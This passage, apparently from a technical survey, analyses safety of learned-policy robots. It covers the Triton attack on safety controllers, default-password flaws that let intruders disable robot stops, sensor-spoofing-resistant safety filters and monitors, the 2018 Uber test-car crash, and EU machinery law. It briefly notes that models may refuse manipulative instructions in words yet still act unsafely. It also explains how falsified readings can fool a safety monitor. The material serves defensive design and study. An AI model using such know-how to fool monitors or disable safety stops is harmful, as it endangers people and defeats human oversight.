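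Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reached a similar conclusion based on 96 papers selected from 290 candidates. Their four nested trust boundaries cover the model, the robot, its supporting systems and the wider effects on society. Research has grown faster on the model and the robot than on the other two. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Liu and colleagues used this survey as one of their main starting sources.

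Gong and colleagues also criticise how researchers test defences against manipulative instructions. Many tests measure whether the language model refuses in words, but a system can do so and still carry out the unsafe action. Liu and colleagues recommend measuring separately how often an attack changes the plan and how often it achieves its physical goal. Suppose an attack changes the plan in 60 of 100 trials but succeeds physically in only 15. The safety controller may have stopped the other 45, or the robot may have been unable to carry out the plan. Repeating the trials in simulation with the controller off would distinguish between these explanations.

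## Attacks on the safety controller's sensors and program

An attacker who cannot get a harmful command past the safety controller can instead change the controller's program so that it doesn't step in, or falsify its sensor readings so that a dangerous situation looks safe. A well-documented attack on a safety controller's program happened at a petrochemical plant in 2017. The equipment was of the same general kind as the safety PLCs that protect robot cells, although the attack involved no robot or learned policy.

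### The Triton intrusion

A plant in Saudi Arabia had a safety system designed to shut the process down in an emergency. Intruders installed malware, now known as Triton, on that system's Schneider Electric Triconex controllers. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), they moved through the company's IT and plant control networks until they reached the safety controllers. The malware gave them complete remote control of those controllers.

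The plant shut down because the malware had bugs. CircleID's *Triton cyberattack causes disruption to critical infrastructure* (2017) quotes FireEye, the security company that investigated, as saying that the controllers brought the plant to a safe state after their redundant processors compared programs and the comparison failed. Such a comparison works well against a fault in one processor, but it would probably have missed an identical change to every processor.

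The intruders seem to have wanted more than a shutdown. FireEye's researchers, quoted by TechTarget, noted that the intruders could have stopped the plant with a halt command but kept trying to install working code. The US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* summarises an indictment of an employee of a Russian defence research institute. The indictment alleges that the conspirators designed Triton to make the safety system operate unsafely while appearing normal.

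CyberScoop's *Trisis investigator says Saudi plant outage could have been prevented* (2019) reports an earlier warning, described by Julian Gutmanis, who responded to the August shutdown. On a Saturday evening in June, the intrusion disrupted one controller. Engineers looked for mechanical and engineering causes but not for an intruder, ruled the outage a malfunction and restarted the plant. In August, the intruders disrupted six controllers. Each outage lasted about a week. Gutmanis also said that the plant's network was secure on paper, but that a poorly configured boundary let the intruders cross from the office side to the plant side.

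ICS-CERT's *HatMan* (2017), an analysis by the US government's industrial cybersecurity team, points out that a disabled safety system does no damage while the process runs correctly, so an attacker who wants to cause harm must also disturb the process. The attacker may not need this second step against a robot whose learned policy often needs correcting, because the policy's own mistakes can cause harm once the safety controller is disabled.

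The FBI recommends isolating networks, locking cabinets and raising an alarm whenever the key switch on a safety controller is in the position that allows reprogramming. ICS-CERT explains that plants find this hard because some software needs live data from the safety controllers, and engineers have to reprogram the controllers fairly often as processes change. A one-way gateway, which lets data out but nothing in, solves part of the problem. On a robot, such a gateway would suit sending out the record of interventions.

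### Robots with similar weaknesses

In the same year, researchers from the Politecnico di Milano and the security company Trend Micro attacked an industrial robot controller. Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues, in *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller*, set three requirements for such a robot: it should sense its surroundings precisely, execute its control program correctly and keep operators safe. They showed that an attacker could use software flaws to violate all three. Boing Boing's *Industrial robotics security is really, really terrible* (2017) lists the safety functions affected:

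- An attacker could disable speed and force limits.
- Emergency override switches could be disabled or hidden.
- The robot could report a false state to its operators.
- It could switch silently from manual to automatic operation.

The last of these is especially dangerous for a technician standing beside an arm because it is in manual mode. A separate safety controller could still enforce a speed limit after an intruder had taken over the ordinary software, unless the intruder could reach that controller too.

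Mobile Industrial Robots' *PSA-007* (2021) warned that robots the company had shipped before June 2020 used a default password on their safety PLC. Anyone on the robot's internal network could use that password to disable the emergency stop function. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2020-10276* describes this function as stopping the robot when an object is too close, which makes it a protective stop. The robot would still navigate normally, so people might not notice the change until the robot failed to stop. An intruder could also change the laser scanner's settings.

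The robots' Wi-Fi access points had default passwords as well. Mobile Industrial Robots' *PSA-002* states that this flaw did not affect the emergency stop. But together, the two flaws gave someone within radio range a route to the safety PLC. CISA's *Mobile Industrial Robots Vehicles and MiR Fleet Software*, a US government advisory, adds that the robots' ordinary software accepted commands over the internal network without authentication. The same intruder could therefore drive the robot and disable its protective stop, the combination ICS-CERT feared in plants.

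The maker gave new robots unique passwords, but owners of older robots had to change the password themselves. An integrator can test for this weakness in minutes by trying the default password from the computer that runs the policy.

Walking robots may be more exposed. *The Missing Layer in Robot Safety Assurance* (2026), a sponsored article by the security company VicOne in The Robot Report, describes Bluetooth flaws that researchers disclosed in September 2025. The flaws gave an attacker full control of the computer on some four-legged and humanoid robots, and the attack could spread from one robot to the next. The article does not mention any specific safety function. But in a design like the Siemens humanoid cell, where software on the robot's own computer has to carry out the stop, an attacker who controlled that computer would also control the stop.

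### Finding every plausible state

A strong password does nothing for a safety controller that receives false readings. Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter*, designed a filter for drones that trusts no particular sensor. It assumes only that at most s of the p sensors are false, without knowing which. In every control period, it does the following:

1. It leaves out s sensors, trying every possible combination.
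2. For each combination, it checks whether the other sensors' recent readings fit one another and the way the drone moves. If they do, it calculates the state they imply.
3. It collects all these plausible states. The true state is among them, because at least one combination leaves out every false sensor.
4. It chooses the command closest to the proposed one that is safe for all of them.

Suppose a robot is 1.00 metre from a wall and has three distance sensors, A, B and C, of which at most one is false. With a gain of 1 per second, the filter allows a speed in metres per second equal to the distance in metres. A and B correctly read 1.00, but an attacker makes C read 2.00. Leaving out C gives two readings that agree, while leaving out A or B gives 1.00 and 2.00, which cannot both be right. The only plausible distance is therefore 1.00 metre, and the filter still allows 1.00 metre per second.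 A filter that averaged the three readings would have used 1.33 metres and allowed 1.33 metres per second.

The table shows what happens with fewer sensors or more false readings. The filter still assumes that at most one sensor is false.

| Situation | Readings | Plausible distances | Permitted speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three sensors, one false | 1.00, 1.00, **2.00** | 1.00 m | 1.00 m/s |
| Two sensors, one reads too long | 1.00, **2.00** | 1.00 or 2.00 m | 1.00 m/s |
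| Two sensors, one reads too short | 1.00, **0.10** | 0.10 or 1.00 m | 0.10 m/s |
| Three sensors, two false and matching | 1.00, **2.00**, **2.00** | 2.00 m | 2.00 m/s |

With two sensors, the filter cannot determine which reading is false, so it uses the shorter distance. The attacker can slow the robot to a crawl but cannot drive it into the wall. In the last row, the assumption is wrong, so the filter rejects the only true reading and allows twice the safe speed.

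Small measurement errors let an attacker make some false distances plausible. If unaltered readings can be off by 5 cm, A might read 0.96 metres and B 1.04. An attacker can then set C to 1.13 so that it agrees with B. Distances of 1.08 to 1.09 metres become plausible, but so are the distances of 0.99 to 1.01 metres consistent with A and B. The filter uses 0.99 metres and stays safe.

Taking the middle reading would also work for three sensors that measure the same distance. The filter is more useful when sensors measure different things. For example, a position reading that never changes contradicts a velocity reading that shows the drone moving.

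*Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) gives a general rule for attacks on up to s sensors. If the robot's state can still be worked out after removing any s sensors, the safety filter gets a finite list of plausible states. If it can still be worked out after removing any 2s sensors, the filter can identify the true state. The rule holds even if the attacker knows everything about the robot and the defence, but it assumes the attacked sensors stay the same throughout.

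### Four attacks on a drone

The drone had to stay inside a square, 12 metres wide in simulation and 6 metres wide in flight. It received two copies of each position and velocity reading, and the researchers falsified one copy of the position reading for one axis.

| Attack | Ordinary filter, simulation | Ordinary filter, flight | Secure filter, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading stuck at a constant value | Left the square | Left the square | Returned and resumed its route |
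| Random noise added | Stayed inside | Stayed inside | Stayed inside |
| Reading shrunk to 20% or 25% | Left the square | Left the square | Returned and resumed its route |
| Reading shifted by 0.5 m (simulation) or 1.5 m (flight) | Stayed inside | Left the square | Safe, but more cautious on one side in flight |

These results support the method, but the flight test was easy. The second set of readings was a software copy of the first, so the two matched perfectly until the attack began, whereas readings from two real sensors always differ slightly. The researchers also turned on the secure filter only after the attack had started, so the trials test recovery more than prevention.

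The safety proof assumes that there is a single command that is safe in every plausible state. When the filter finds no such command, it tells the drone to hover. Hovering requires a reasonable estimate of the drone's motion. The flight controller still had an accurate estimate in these tests because the researchers falsified only the data sent to the filter. A false satellite signal might also mislead the flight controller.

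### When a monitor can still decide to switch

A monitor that switches to a backup controller has the same difficulty, since it must judge from possibly false readings whether the machine is near the edge of the safe set. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) works out when it can make this judgement. The paper applies the results to mobile phone networks, where a learned policy balances the load between radio cells and the monitor relies partly on reports from phones. The study used proofs and simulations, but no robots.

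Suppose an attacker controls q measurement channels, and the readings have no noise. A monitor that interrupts the policy only when danger is near can guarantee safety only if the safety-relevant quantity can be determined from the channels that remain after any 2q are removed. If all the sensors measure the same distance, the robot needs at least 2q + 1 of them, which is three if one may be false and five if two may be.

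The number doubles because the attacker can exploit the monitor's inability to tell which readings are false. If two of four sensors read 1.00 metre and two read 2.00, either pair could be false. More computing power or training data would not help, because both explanations fit the readings exactly. The attack also requires that the policy can bring the machine into the state the attacker is hiding.

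Al-Eryani simulated this attack against several monitors. A load deviation above 1 meant that a cell was overloaded.

| How the monitor decides | Largest deviation | Backup takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Believes one plausible state, which the attacker selects | 52.9 | Never |
| Switches as soon as plausible states disagree | 0.228 | Step 5 |
| Switches when the worst plausible state reaches the trigger | 0.580 | Step 13 |

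The monitor in the last row uses the same reasoning as the secure drone filter. It stays safe even with too few reliable channels, but it may interrupt a policy that was doing nothing wrong. With noise, the plausible states can differ in the safety-relevant quantity by at most

D = 2v/γ

where v is the limit on the noise and γ measures how clearly a change in that quantity still shows after removing the worst 2q channels. To avoid needless interruptions, D must be no larger than the gap between the policy's normal operating range and the trigger. In Al-Eryani's example, γ is 0.913 and the gap is 0.10. A noise limit of 0.01 gives D ≈ 0.02, which is fine, but a limit of 0.1 gives 0.22, which is too large.

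Protecting a few channels can help more than adding many exposed ones. In a network of six cells with six phone-based channels, two trusted counters inside the base stations let the monitor tolerate one false channel. With three, it could tolerate all six being false, because those counters alone determined the state. The numbers apply only to that network, but a robot designer can likewise check whether the safety controller could work out the distance it needs from its protected sensors alone.

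When Al-Eryani fitted the model to recorded data, an error of about 0.14% raised the apparent number of tolerable false channels from one to three, so a designer who relied on that figure would have badly overestimated the protection.

### Sharing a camera, computer, clock or update channel

The number of sensors is a useful measure only if one event cannot falsify several of them at once. Similarly, the learned policy and the safety controller count as separate only if one event cannot compromise both, and they often share equipment.

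| Shared part | What one fault or attacker can do | How to separate it | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera or scanner | Hide a person from both | Give the safety controller a different kind of sensor | More equipment to calibrate and clean, and more false alarms |
| Computer | Delay or alter both programs | Run the safety controller on its own hardware | Cost, space, power and wiring |
| Clock | Make old sensor readings look new to both | Build a timer into the safety controller | Designers must match up two sets of timestamps |
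| Update channel | Replace both programs with one stolen password | Use separate accounts and a physical key switch | Slower updates, including security fixes |

Most of these weaknesses appear in earlier cases. The policy and the filter used the same camera in Agarwal's arm experiments, and Desai's simulated drones crashed when the computer ran the backup too late. The mobile robots used a laser scanner for both navigation and protective stops.

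Sharing a camera between the policy and the safety controller is risky because the same error can cause a danger and hide it. Suppose the camera misses a person once in 1,000 hours, and the policy then moves the robot towards that person. If the safety controller uses the same camera, nothing prevents the collision. If it has its own scanner, which independently misses a person one time in 10,000, both sensors miss the person about once in 10 million hours. An attacker could still target both sensors, but would need a separate trick for each.

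Separate passwords and a protected timer cost little, so there is rarely a good reason to omit them. A second sensor is harder to justify on a small household robot than in a factory cell, where people already rely on a light curtain. Separate update channels make a controller harder for attackers to change, but often harder for its owner to update too. Schneider Electric released a fix for its controllers in June 2018, but nearly four years later the FBI warned that vulnerable versions were still in use.

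### Stops that an attacker can force

More sensors also give an attacker more ways to stop the robot. The effect depends on how the safety controller combines them.

| Rule for stopping | Sensors to falsify to hide a person | Sensors to falsify to force a stop |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 | 1 |
| Two sensors, either can stop the robot | 2 | 1 |
| Two sensors, both must agree | 1 | 2 |
| Three sensors, any two must agree | 2 | 2 |

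Two sensors that can each stop the robot protect people well but double the false alarms, even without an attacker. If each sensor gives one false alarm every 40 hours, the robot stops needlessly about once every 20 hours. Adding a third sensor and requiring a majority to stop the robot makes it harder for an attacker to prevent a needed stop or trigger a needless one.

No rule prevents forced stops entirely. In Al-Eryani's network, an attacker who could raise the load to the trigger level could activate the backup at will. Some attackers do not need to falsify anything. A phone can accurately report a poor connection that its owner created on purpose, and a person who steps in front of a robot's scanner produces a correct reading. Signing messages does not prevent either attack.

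A forced stop is usually better than a collision, but it can still be disruptive. If each stop takes three minutes, including the reset, an attacker who triggers one every 15 minutes eliminates a fifth of the robot's working time. Staff may then turn off the sensor that seems to be causing the stops, which disables a safety function without the attacker having to break into the controller. An attacker may also use the stop itself to cause harm if the robot is a humanoid that may fall when it stops, or an arm holding a heavy part over a person.

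Limiting the number of stops per hour would be a mistake, because an attacker could use up the allowance and then create a real danger. The robot loses less working time if it slows down when the sensors disagree and stops only when the worst plausible distance requires it. The safety controller should also record which sensor triggered each stop, and somebody should investigate repeated stops as possible attacks. At the Saudi plant, engineers had two months to investigate the first unexplained shutdown before the second occurred.

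## The 2018 Uber test-car crash: two safety systems and no clear owner

Developers, not just attackers, sometimes turn off safety functions. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group did so for technical reasons with the automatic braking on its self-driving test cars. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these cars, a modified Volvo XC90, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, described the crash in its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

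### From detection to impact

The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes and was travelling at about 45 mph, the speed limit. One operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The driving system located objects with radar, cameras and lidar (laser ranging), classified each one and predicted where it would go.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
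| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; system plans to steer around it |
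| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, too late to steer around; system holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | System sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | Operator turns the wheel, which disengages the system |

The system tracked the woman for more than five seconds before the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian. The car hit her at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

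### Learned parts and written rules

Calling the whole driving system a learned policy would be wrong. The NTSB mentions that developers of such systems rely on machine learning, but does not identify which parts of its system Uber had trained from data. Developers usually train software to recognise objects, so the classifier was probably learned, at least in part. The path predictor may have been partly learned too.

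The most damaging decisions appear to have been rules written by engineers. Whenever an object's classification changed, the system discarded its record of where the object had been. It treated anything classified as "other" as stationary. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to watch for them. Wavering between "vehicle" and "bicycle" is an ordinary classifier fault, but discarding the record made it dangerous, because each change erased the evidence that the woman was moving sideways into the car's lane.

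### The second without braking

Uber's engineers also wrote a rule for emergencies, which they defined as situations where avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 m/s² or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the system held back its braking for one second to allow time for it to rule out a false alarm and for the operator to take over. It did not alert the operator when this second began. If the permitted braking could still prevent the collision after the delay, the system used it. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact.

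The rule works for false alarms but fails when the hazard is real. When the delay began, the car was doing 19.3 metres per second and, judging from its recorded speeds, was about 22 metres from the woman. To stop in that distance d, it needed to brake at v²/2d = 19.3²/(2 × 22) ≈ 8.5 m/s². Police tests showed that the car could brake at about 9.0 m/s² on that road, so in theory it could just have stopped in time. A second later, about 3.5 metres remained, and stopping would have required more than 40 m/s². If a real hazard stays in the way, an emergency that requires braking above the limit before the delay will require far more after it.

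Even without the delay, the car would still have hit a stationary person at about 30 mph if the system had kept to its two limits, because the braking would have built up too slowly. After the crash, Uber raised the build-up limit to 20 m/s³, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 22 mph. These estimates ignore the time the brakes take to respond.

### Volvo's braking, switched off

Volvo had fitted the car with its own collision warning and automatic braking, sold as City Safety. It stayed on while a person drove and switched off automatically when Uber's experimental software took over. Volvo gave Uber the access it needed to set this up, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*.

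The first reason the two companies gave was that both systems' radars used the same frequencies, so each could misread the other's signals. The second was that the car's brake module had no rule for choosing between two braking commands that arrived together. Uber limited its own system's braking for a separate reason, to reduce "the potential for erratic vehicle behavior", according to the investigators' preliminary findings quoted in *NTSB Sheds New Light on Self-Driving Uber's Fatal Pedestrian Collision*.

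Volvo later simulated what City Safety would have done, using 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. In 17 variations the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The NTSB also says City Safety could avoid or soften a collision with a pedestrian only at speeds up to 43 mph, and the car was going slightly faster than that when the braking would have begun. But when Britain's Thatcham Research repeated the scenario on a test track with the same model of car and a dummy pushing a bicycle, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly. Together, the tests make it likely that City Safety would have reduced the impact speed considerably,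 but they are weaker evidence that it would have prevented the collision.

City Safety would have started braking only 0.2 seconds before Uber's system recognised the emergency. Its main advantage then was that it would have braked hard straight away. It also had its own sensors and software, whereas Uber's emergency rule depended on the same classifications and predictions that had already failed.

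### One person as the last safeguard

With City Safety off and the driving system's braking limited, the operator was the only remaining protection in an emergency. Safety pilots in the X-62A fighter also served as monitor, switch and backup, but the aircraft carried two people. Uber had used two operators per car until autumn 2017, when it gave both jobs to one person so that it could run more cars.

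The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. The last glance down began six seconds before impact and lasted about five seconds. The operator had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode, and the NTSB attributes the inattention to automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. A human safeguard therefore weakens as the automation improves, because the operator is less likely to be watching when a failure occurs.

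In the eleven months to February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its phone policy. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. Each car had a camera pointed at the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video.

An attentive operator could probably have prevented the crash. City Safety's warning might have helped even an inattentive one. It would have come 2.5 seconds before impact, leaving the operator a little over a second to look up, recognise the danger and start braking fully in time to stop.

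### Who controlled what

| Party | What it controlled |
|---|---|
| Volvo | City Safety, the brake module, and the access that let Uber switch City Safety off |
| Uber | The driving system and its braking limits, the use of that access, and the number and supervision of operators |
| Operator | The steering wheel, pedals and disengagement knob, but not the system's braking rules |
| Arizona | Permission to test on its roads |
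| NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator | Vehicle safety standards, none of which covered automatic braking or automated driving |

No one was clearly responsible for comparing the protection the car lost with the protection that replaced it. Volvo was responsible for City Safety, its braking system, which was switched off. Uber had no formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager, so its head of operations took on that role without any safety management experience. Arizona did not require an application from companies that tested with a person on board. Federal law did not require City Safety, so switching it off did not violate any federal standard.

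No one was responsible for choosing between two braking commands either. Volvo had not designed the brake module to choose between them, and Uber avoided the question by ensuring that only one system could send a command.

### Probable cause and recommendations

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system because of the phone. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and a lack of measures against their complacency, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited the pedestrian's decision to cross away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight, as contributing factors.

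The loss of City Safety appears among the findings but not in the statement of probable cause. The findings support a broader remedy than a more disciplined operator, since Uber had removed or weakened several other protections before it came to depend on the operator's attention. Someone who read only the statement of probable cause could miss the need for that broader remedy.

The agency recommended that Uber finish setting up a safety management system, a company-wide method for finding and controlling risks. The system had to include safety policy, risk management, checks that the controls work, and training and communication. Risk management should have prompted an assessment before anyone switched off City Safety, and the checks should have led supervisors to watch the videos. Another developer later acquired Uber's group, and the agency closed this recommendation in April 2024, according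 to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*.

The other recommendations dealt with outside review. The agency asked NHTSA to make developers submit safety self-assessments and then to evaluate them. At the time, 16 companies had submitted one voluntarily, while 62 held permits to test in California alone. The agency also asked Arizona to require an application with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and to have experts review the application before granting a permit.

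### Can two braking systems share a car?

Uber and Volvo had a real objection to running both systems. If the systems' radars interfere with each other, each may detect obstacles that don't exist or miss ones that do. A second system also adds its own false alarms, and braking unnecessarily is dangerous in traffic. In the 18 months before the crash, Uber's self-driving cars were involved in 37 crashes and incidents, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car.

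Within nine months of the crash, the companies nevertheless solved both problems they had named. Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on a priority rule for the brakes. When testing resumed in December 2018, City Safety stayed on. The interference was therefore a good reason not to run the two systems together as they were, but it did little to justify testing on public roads without an equivalent replacement for City Safety.

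Uber also removed the one-second delay and reported no increase in false alarms. But it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, where the braking distance is less than a third of that at 45 mph. The system could wait until an object was much closer before deciding, so the result is weak evidence about false alarms at higher speeds.

A design that keeps both systems needs an arbiter, a component that decides which command reaches the brakes.

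| Rule | Only the emergency system detects a person | The emergency system gives a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Driving system always wins | Car does not brake | Car does not brake |
| Stronger braking command wins | Car brakes | Car brakes needlessly |
| Priority depends on circumstances | Depends on the rule | Depends on the rule |

Uber and Volvo chose the last option. It can handle special cases, but engineers have to test every circumstance the rule distinguishes. Letting the stronger command win is easier to check. If the driving system requests b₁ and the emergency system b₂, the brakes apply

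b = max(b₁, b₂)

The driving system can then add braking but never cancel it. In Tempe, the driving system requested almost no braking during the one-second delay, so City Safety's request would have taken effect.

This rule does not settle conflicts between braking and steering, which share the tyres' limited grip. If grip limits total acceleration to g, braking at b leaves at most √(g² − b²) for turning. With a limit of 9 m/s², braking at 8 m/s² leaves about 4 m/s². Braking may therefore make a planned swerve around a person impossible, so the arbiter has to send the driving system a signal as soon as it brakes. Otherwise the driving system may try to follow a path the car can no longer take, or speed up again as soon as the braking ends.

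The arbiter belongs in the brake module or another part that the driving system cannot alter. Engineers should also reverse the Tempe arrangement, so that the driving system can engage only while the emergency braking signals that it is working. They can test this by disconnecting City Safety's radar and trying to engage the driving system, and test the arbiter by sending it commands from both systems at once. The two systems would still share one set of brakes, so if the brakes failed, neither system could stop the car.

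### What the 2026 rules ask for

A UN vehicle-standards forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. The rules take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Manufacturers will need a safety management system, much as the Tempe investigators recommended for Uber. They must also present a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough for the market. National or state testing rules would still matter for a test car like Uber's, because it is not being brought to market.

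The rules rely more on these documents and on monitoring vehicles in service than on pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. An amendment proposed shortly before the vote, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), concerns how manufacturers describe a system's response to failures. It lists fallback operation, redundancy, diversity of systems and the removal of automated functions. Under that wording, an independent braking system is one of several possible responses.

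A related proposal for car brakes, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R13-H* (2026), would set requirements for secondary braking in automated vehicles and let manufacturers disable the braking controls while the system drives. A person on board might then be unable to brake, so safety would depend more on the automatic fallback.

A fallback that waits for the driving system to report a failure would not have helped in Tempe, because Uber's system reported no sensor or system faults during the trip. A safety case for a similar car would need to explain what makes the car brake when the driving system is working as designed but is wrong about what is in front of the car.

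## European law and the suppliers: who answers for each side of the interface

No law required anyone in Tempe to compare the protection the car lost with the protection that replaced it. European machinery law makes the manufacturer responsible for that kind of comparison. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), or Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027 and adds rules on machine learning and deliberate interference.

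Suppose a robot maker buys a learned policy from a model developer and sells it with a robot arm. An integrator installs the arm in a factory cell with a light curtain and a safety controller. A year later, the developer sends a new version of the policy over the network, and the arm starts picking up 10 kg castings, where the old version never lifted more than 5 kg. With the figures used earlier for a factory arm, the heavier load adds 100 milliseconds to the stopping time, so the curtain is now 160 mm too close to the arm.

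Several laws bear on this update, and they start on different dates.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Duty to report attacks under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 9 December 2026 | New Product Liability Directive, for products that reach the market after that day |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
| 11 December 2027 | Most of the Cyber Resilience Act's other duties |
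| 2 August 2028 | AI requirements that the European Commission must add to the Machinery Regulation |

### Who counts as the manufacturer

The manufacturer must assess the risks, meet the safety requirements, keep the technical documents for ten years and attach the CE mark, which declares that the machine complies. In the example, the integrator is the manufacturer of the finished cell. An arm without a tool or a task is "partly completed machinery", so the robot maker supplies a narrower declaration and assembly instructions. The arm must still meet the requirements relevant to it. If the arm arrived with a gripper and a policy that could already pack boxes, it might count as a complete machine, and the main duties would move to the robot maker.

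This scheme barely covers the model developer. Its policy is neither machinery nor a safety component. A safety component must perform a safety function, and the machine must be able to work without it, but the arm cannot do its job without the policy.

The integrator therefore answers for software that another company trained and that the integrator probably cannot inspect. Authorities may demand source code when they need it to check compliance, but the legal definition requires something people can understand, and a file of several billion parameters doesn't meet it.

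### What the law requires at the interface

The safety requirements in the Machinery Regulation cover much of what crosses between the policy and the safety controller.

| Requirement | What it means in the cell |
|---|---|
| Connecting another device must not create a hazard | The policy's computer cannot push the arm past its limits |
| Safety-critical software and data need protection against accidental and intentional corruption | An intruder cannot change the speed limit or the controller's program |
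| Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning | The policy cannot loosen its own limits |
| The machine must collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration | The cell records who raised a limit, and when |
| A log of safety-software versions must cover five years after each upload | Investigators can find out which version was running |
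| Nothing the machine holds may fall or fly out | Something has to check the gripper's "open" command |

The requirement in the last row is awkward for an arm whose safety system does not monitor its tool. The requirement in the second row would probably rule out a default password like the one on older mobile robots' safety controllers.

Errors in the control system's logic must not lead to hazardous situations. Nobody can guarantee that a learned policy is free of errors, so the integrator has to show that the safety controller and the guards prevent those errors from creating hazards. If the integrator relies on the policy itself for safety, for example to keep a blade pointing away from the worker, the policy is arguably safety-critical software too, in which case it needs the same protection against tampering.

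Machines with "self-evolving" behaviour must also stay within their defined task and movement space. Safety planes can enforce the movement space, but few safety controllers can restrict a machine to its task, and a policy that follows any spoken instruction may not have a defined task. The integrator could write a list of permitted tasks and add an authorisation gate like the one in *AuthGuard-R*.

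Humanoids have difficulty meeting these rules. After a normal stop, the machine must cut the power to its motors. An operational stop may leave the power on, but the machine must then monitor the standstill. The humanoid in the Siemens cell has no certified component for that. If the state of the art makes a requirement impossible to meet, the design must come as close as it can, so a humanoid maker could argue that full compliance is not yet possible.

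### When an outside body has to assess the machine

A notified body is an independent organisation that a government has approved to assess products. Light curtains and safety controllers need assessment by a notified body only if their maker has not fully applied suitable harmonised standards, the European standards that give a presumption of compliance. The Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the Commission, set out this distinction in draft minutes of its April meeting. Learned systems with self-evolving behaviour that ensure safety functions always need this assessment. If such a system comes as part of a machine, the notified body assesses only that system.

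The policy in the example is in neither group. This gives the robot maker a good reason to keep learned components out of the safety function. It also means no notified body has to examine the policy, although the policy determines how often the safety controller must intervene.

The law does not define "self-evolving". A person detector that keeps learning in the factory clearly qualifies, but one that its developer trained once and then froze may not, even though its behaviour is just as hard to specify. A narrow reading would exempt many vision models, since their parameters stay fixed between updates. A robot maker would be wise to plan for an outside assessment either way.

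The industry paper *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025) warns that companies may interpret and apply the new provisions differently. According to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), industry associations wanted outside assessment of learned systems to start at least 24 months after the Commission had settled the matter in its official guide. ETUC strongly opposed the delay. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, which covers changes up to 27 July 2026, lists no such postponement.

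### When an update creates a new manufacturer

Anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties for it, including the assessment. The only exception is for people who modify their own machines for private use. A software update can count, but only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The machine is already on the market or in service.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
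- The change creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- The machine then needs new guards or protective devices that require a change to its safety control system, or it needs extra measures for stability or mechanical strength.

The table applies these conditions to several updates that the manufacturer did not plan.

| Effect of the update | Remedy | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|---|
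| Arm grips shiny parts more reliably | None needed | No |
| Arm lifts 10 kg castings in a roomy cell | Move the existing curtain back 160 mm | Probably not |
| Arm lifts 10 kg castings in a cramped cell | Add a scanner and reprogram the safety controller | Yes |
| Humanoid walks faster and may tip over | Add protection against falling | Yes |

The second and third rows involve the same software and danger, but the legal result depends on whether the cell has space to move a curtain. Where there is space, the employer still has a separate duty under European law to keep work equipment safe, but it can act only if someone explains what the new version does.

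An integrator can avoid much of this trouble by planning for updates in the first risk assessment. The assessment could allow any future version of the policy that keeps the robot inside the safety planes, moves it at no more than 1 metre per second and lifts no more than 10 kg. The integrator would place the light curtain for the worst case within those limits. Updates within the limits are then planned and add no risk the integrator has not already assessed. The weight limit needs its own sensor, such as a scale under the bin.

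It can be hard to tell who carried out a modification that arrived as an overnight update. The developer wrote the new version, the robot maker may have passed it on, and somebody at the factory may have pressed "accept". This is the only point where the developer could become the manufacturer under machinery law. A sensible contract would block the update until the integrator approved it for that cell.

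### What changed in July 2026

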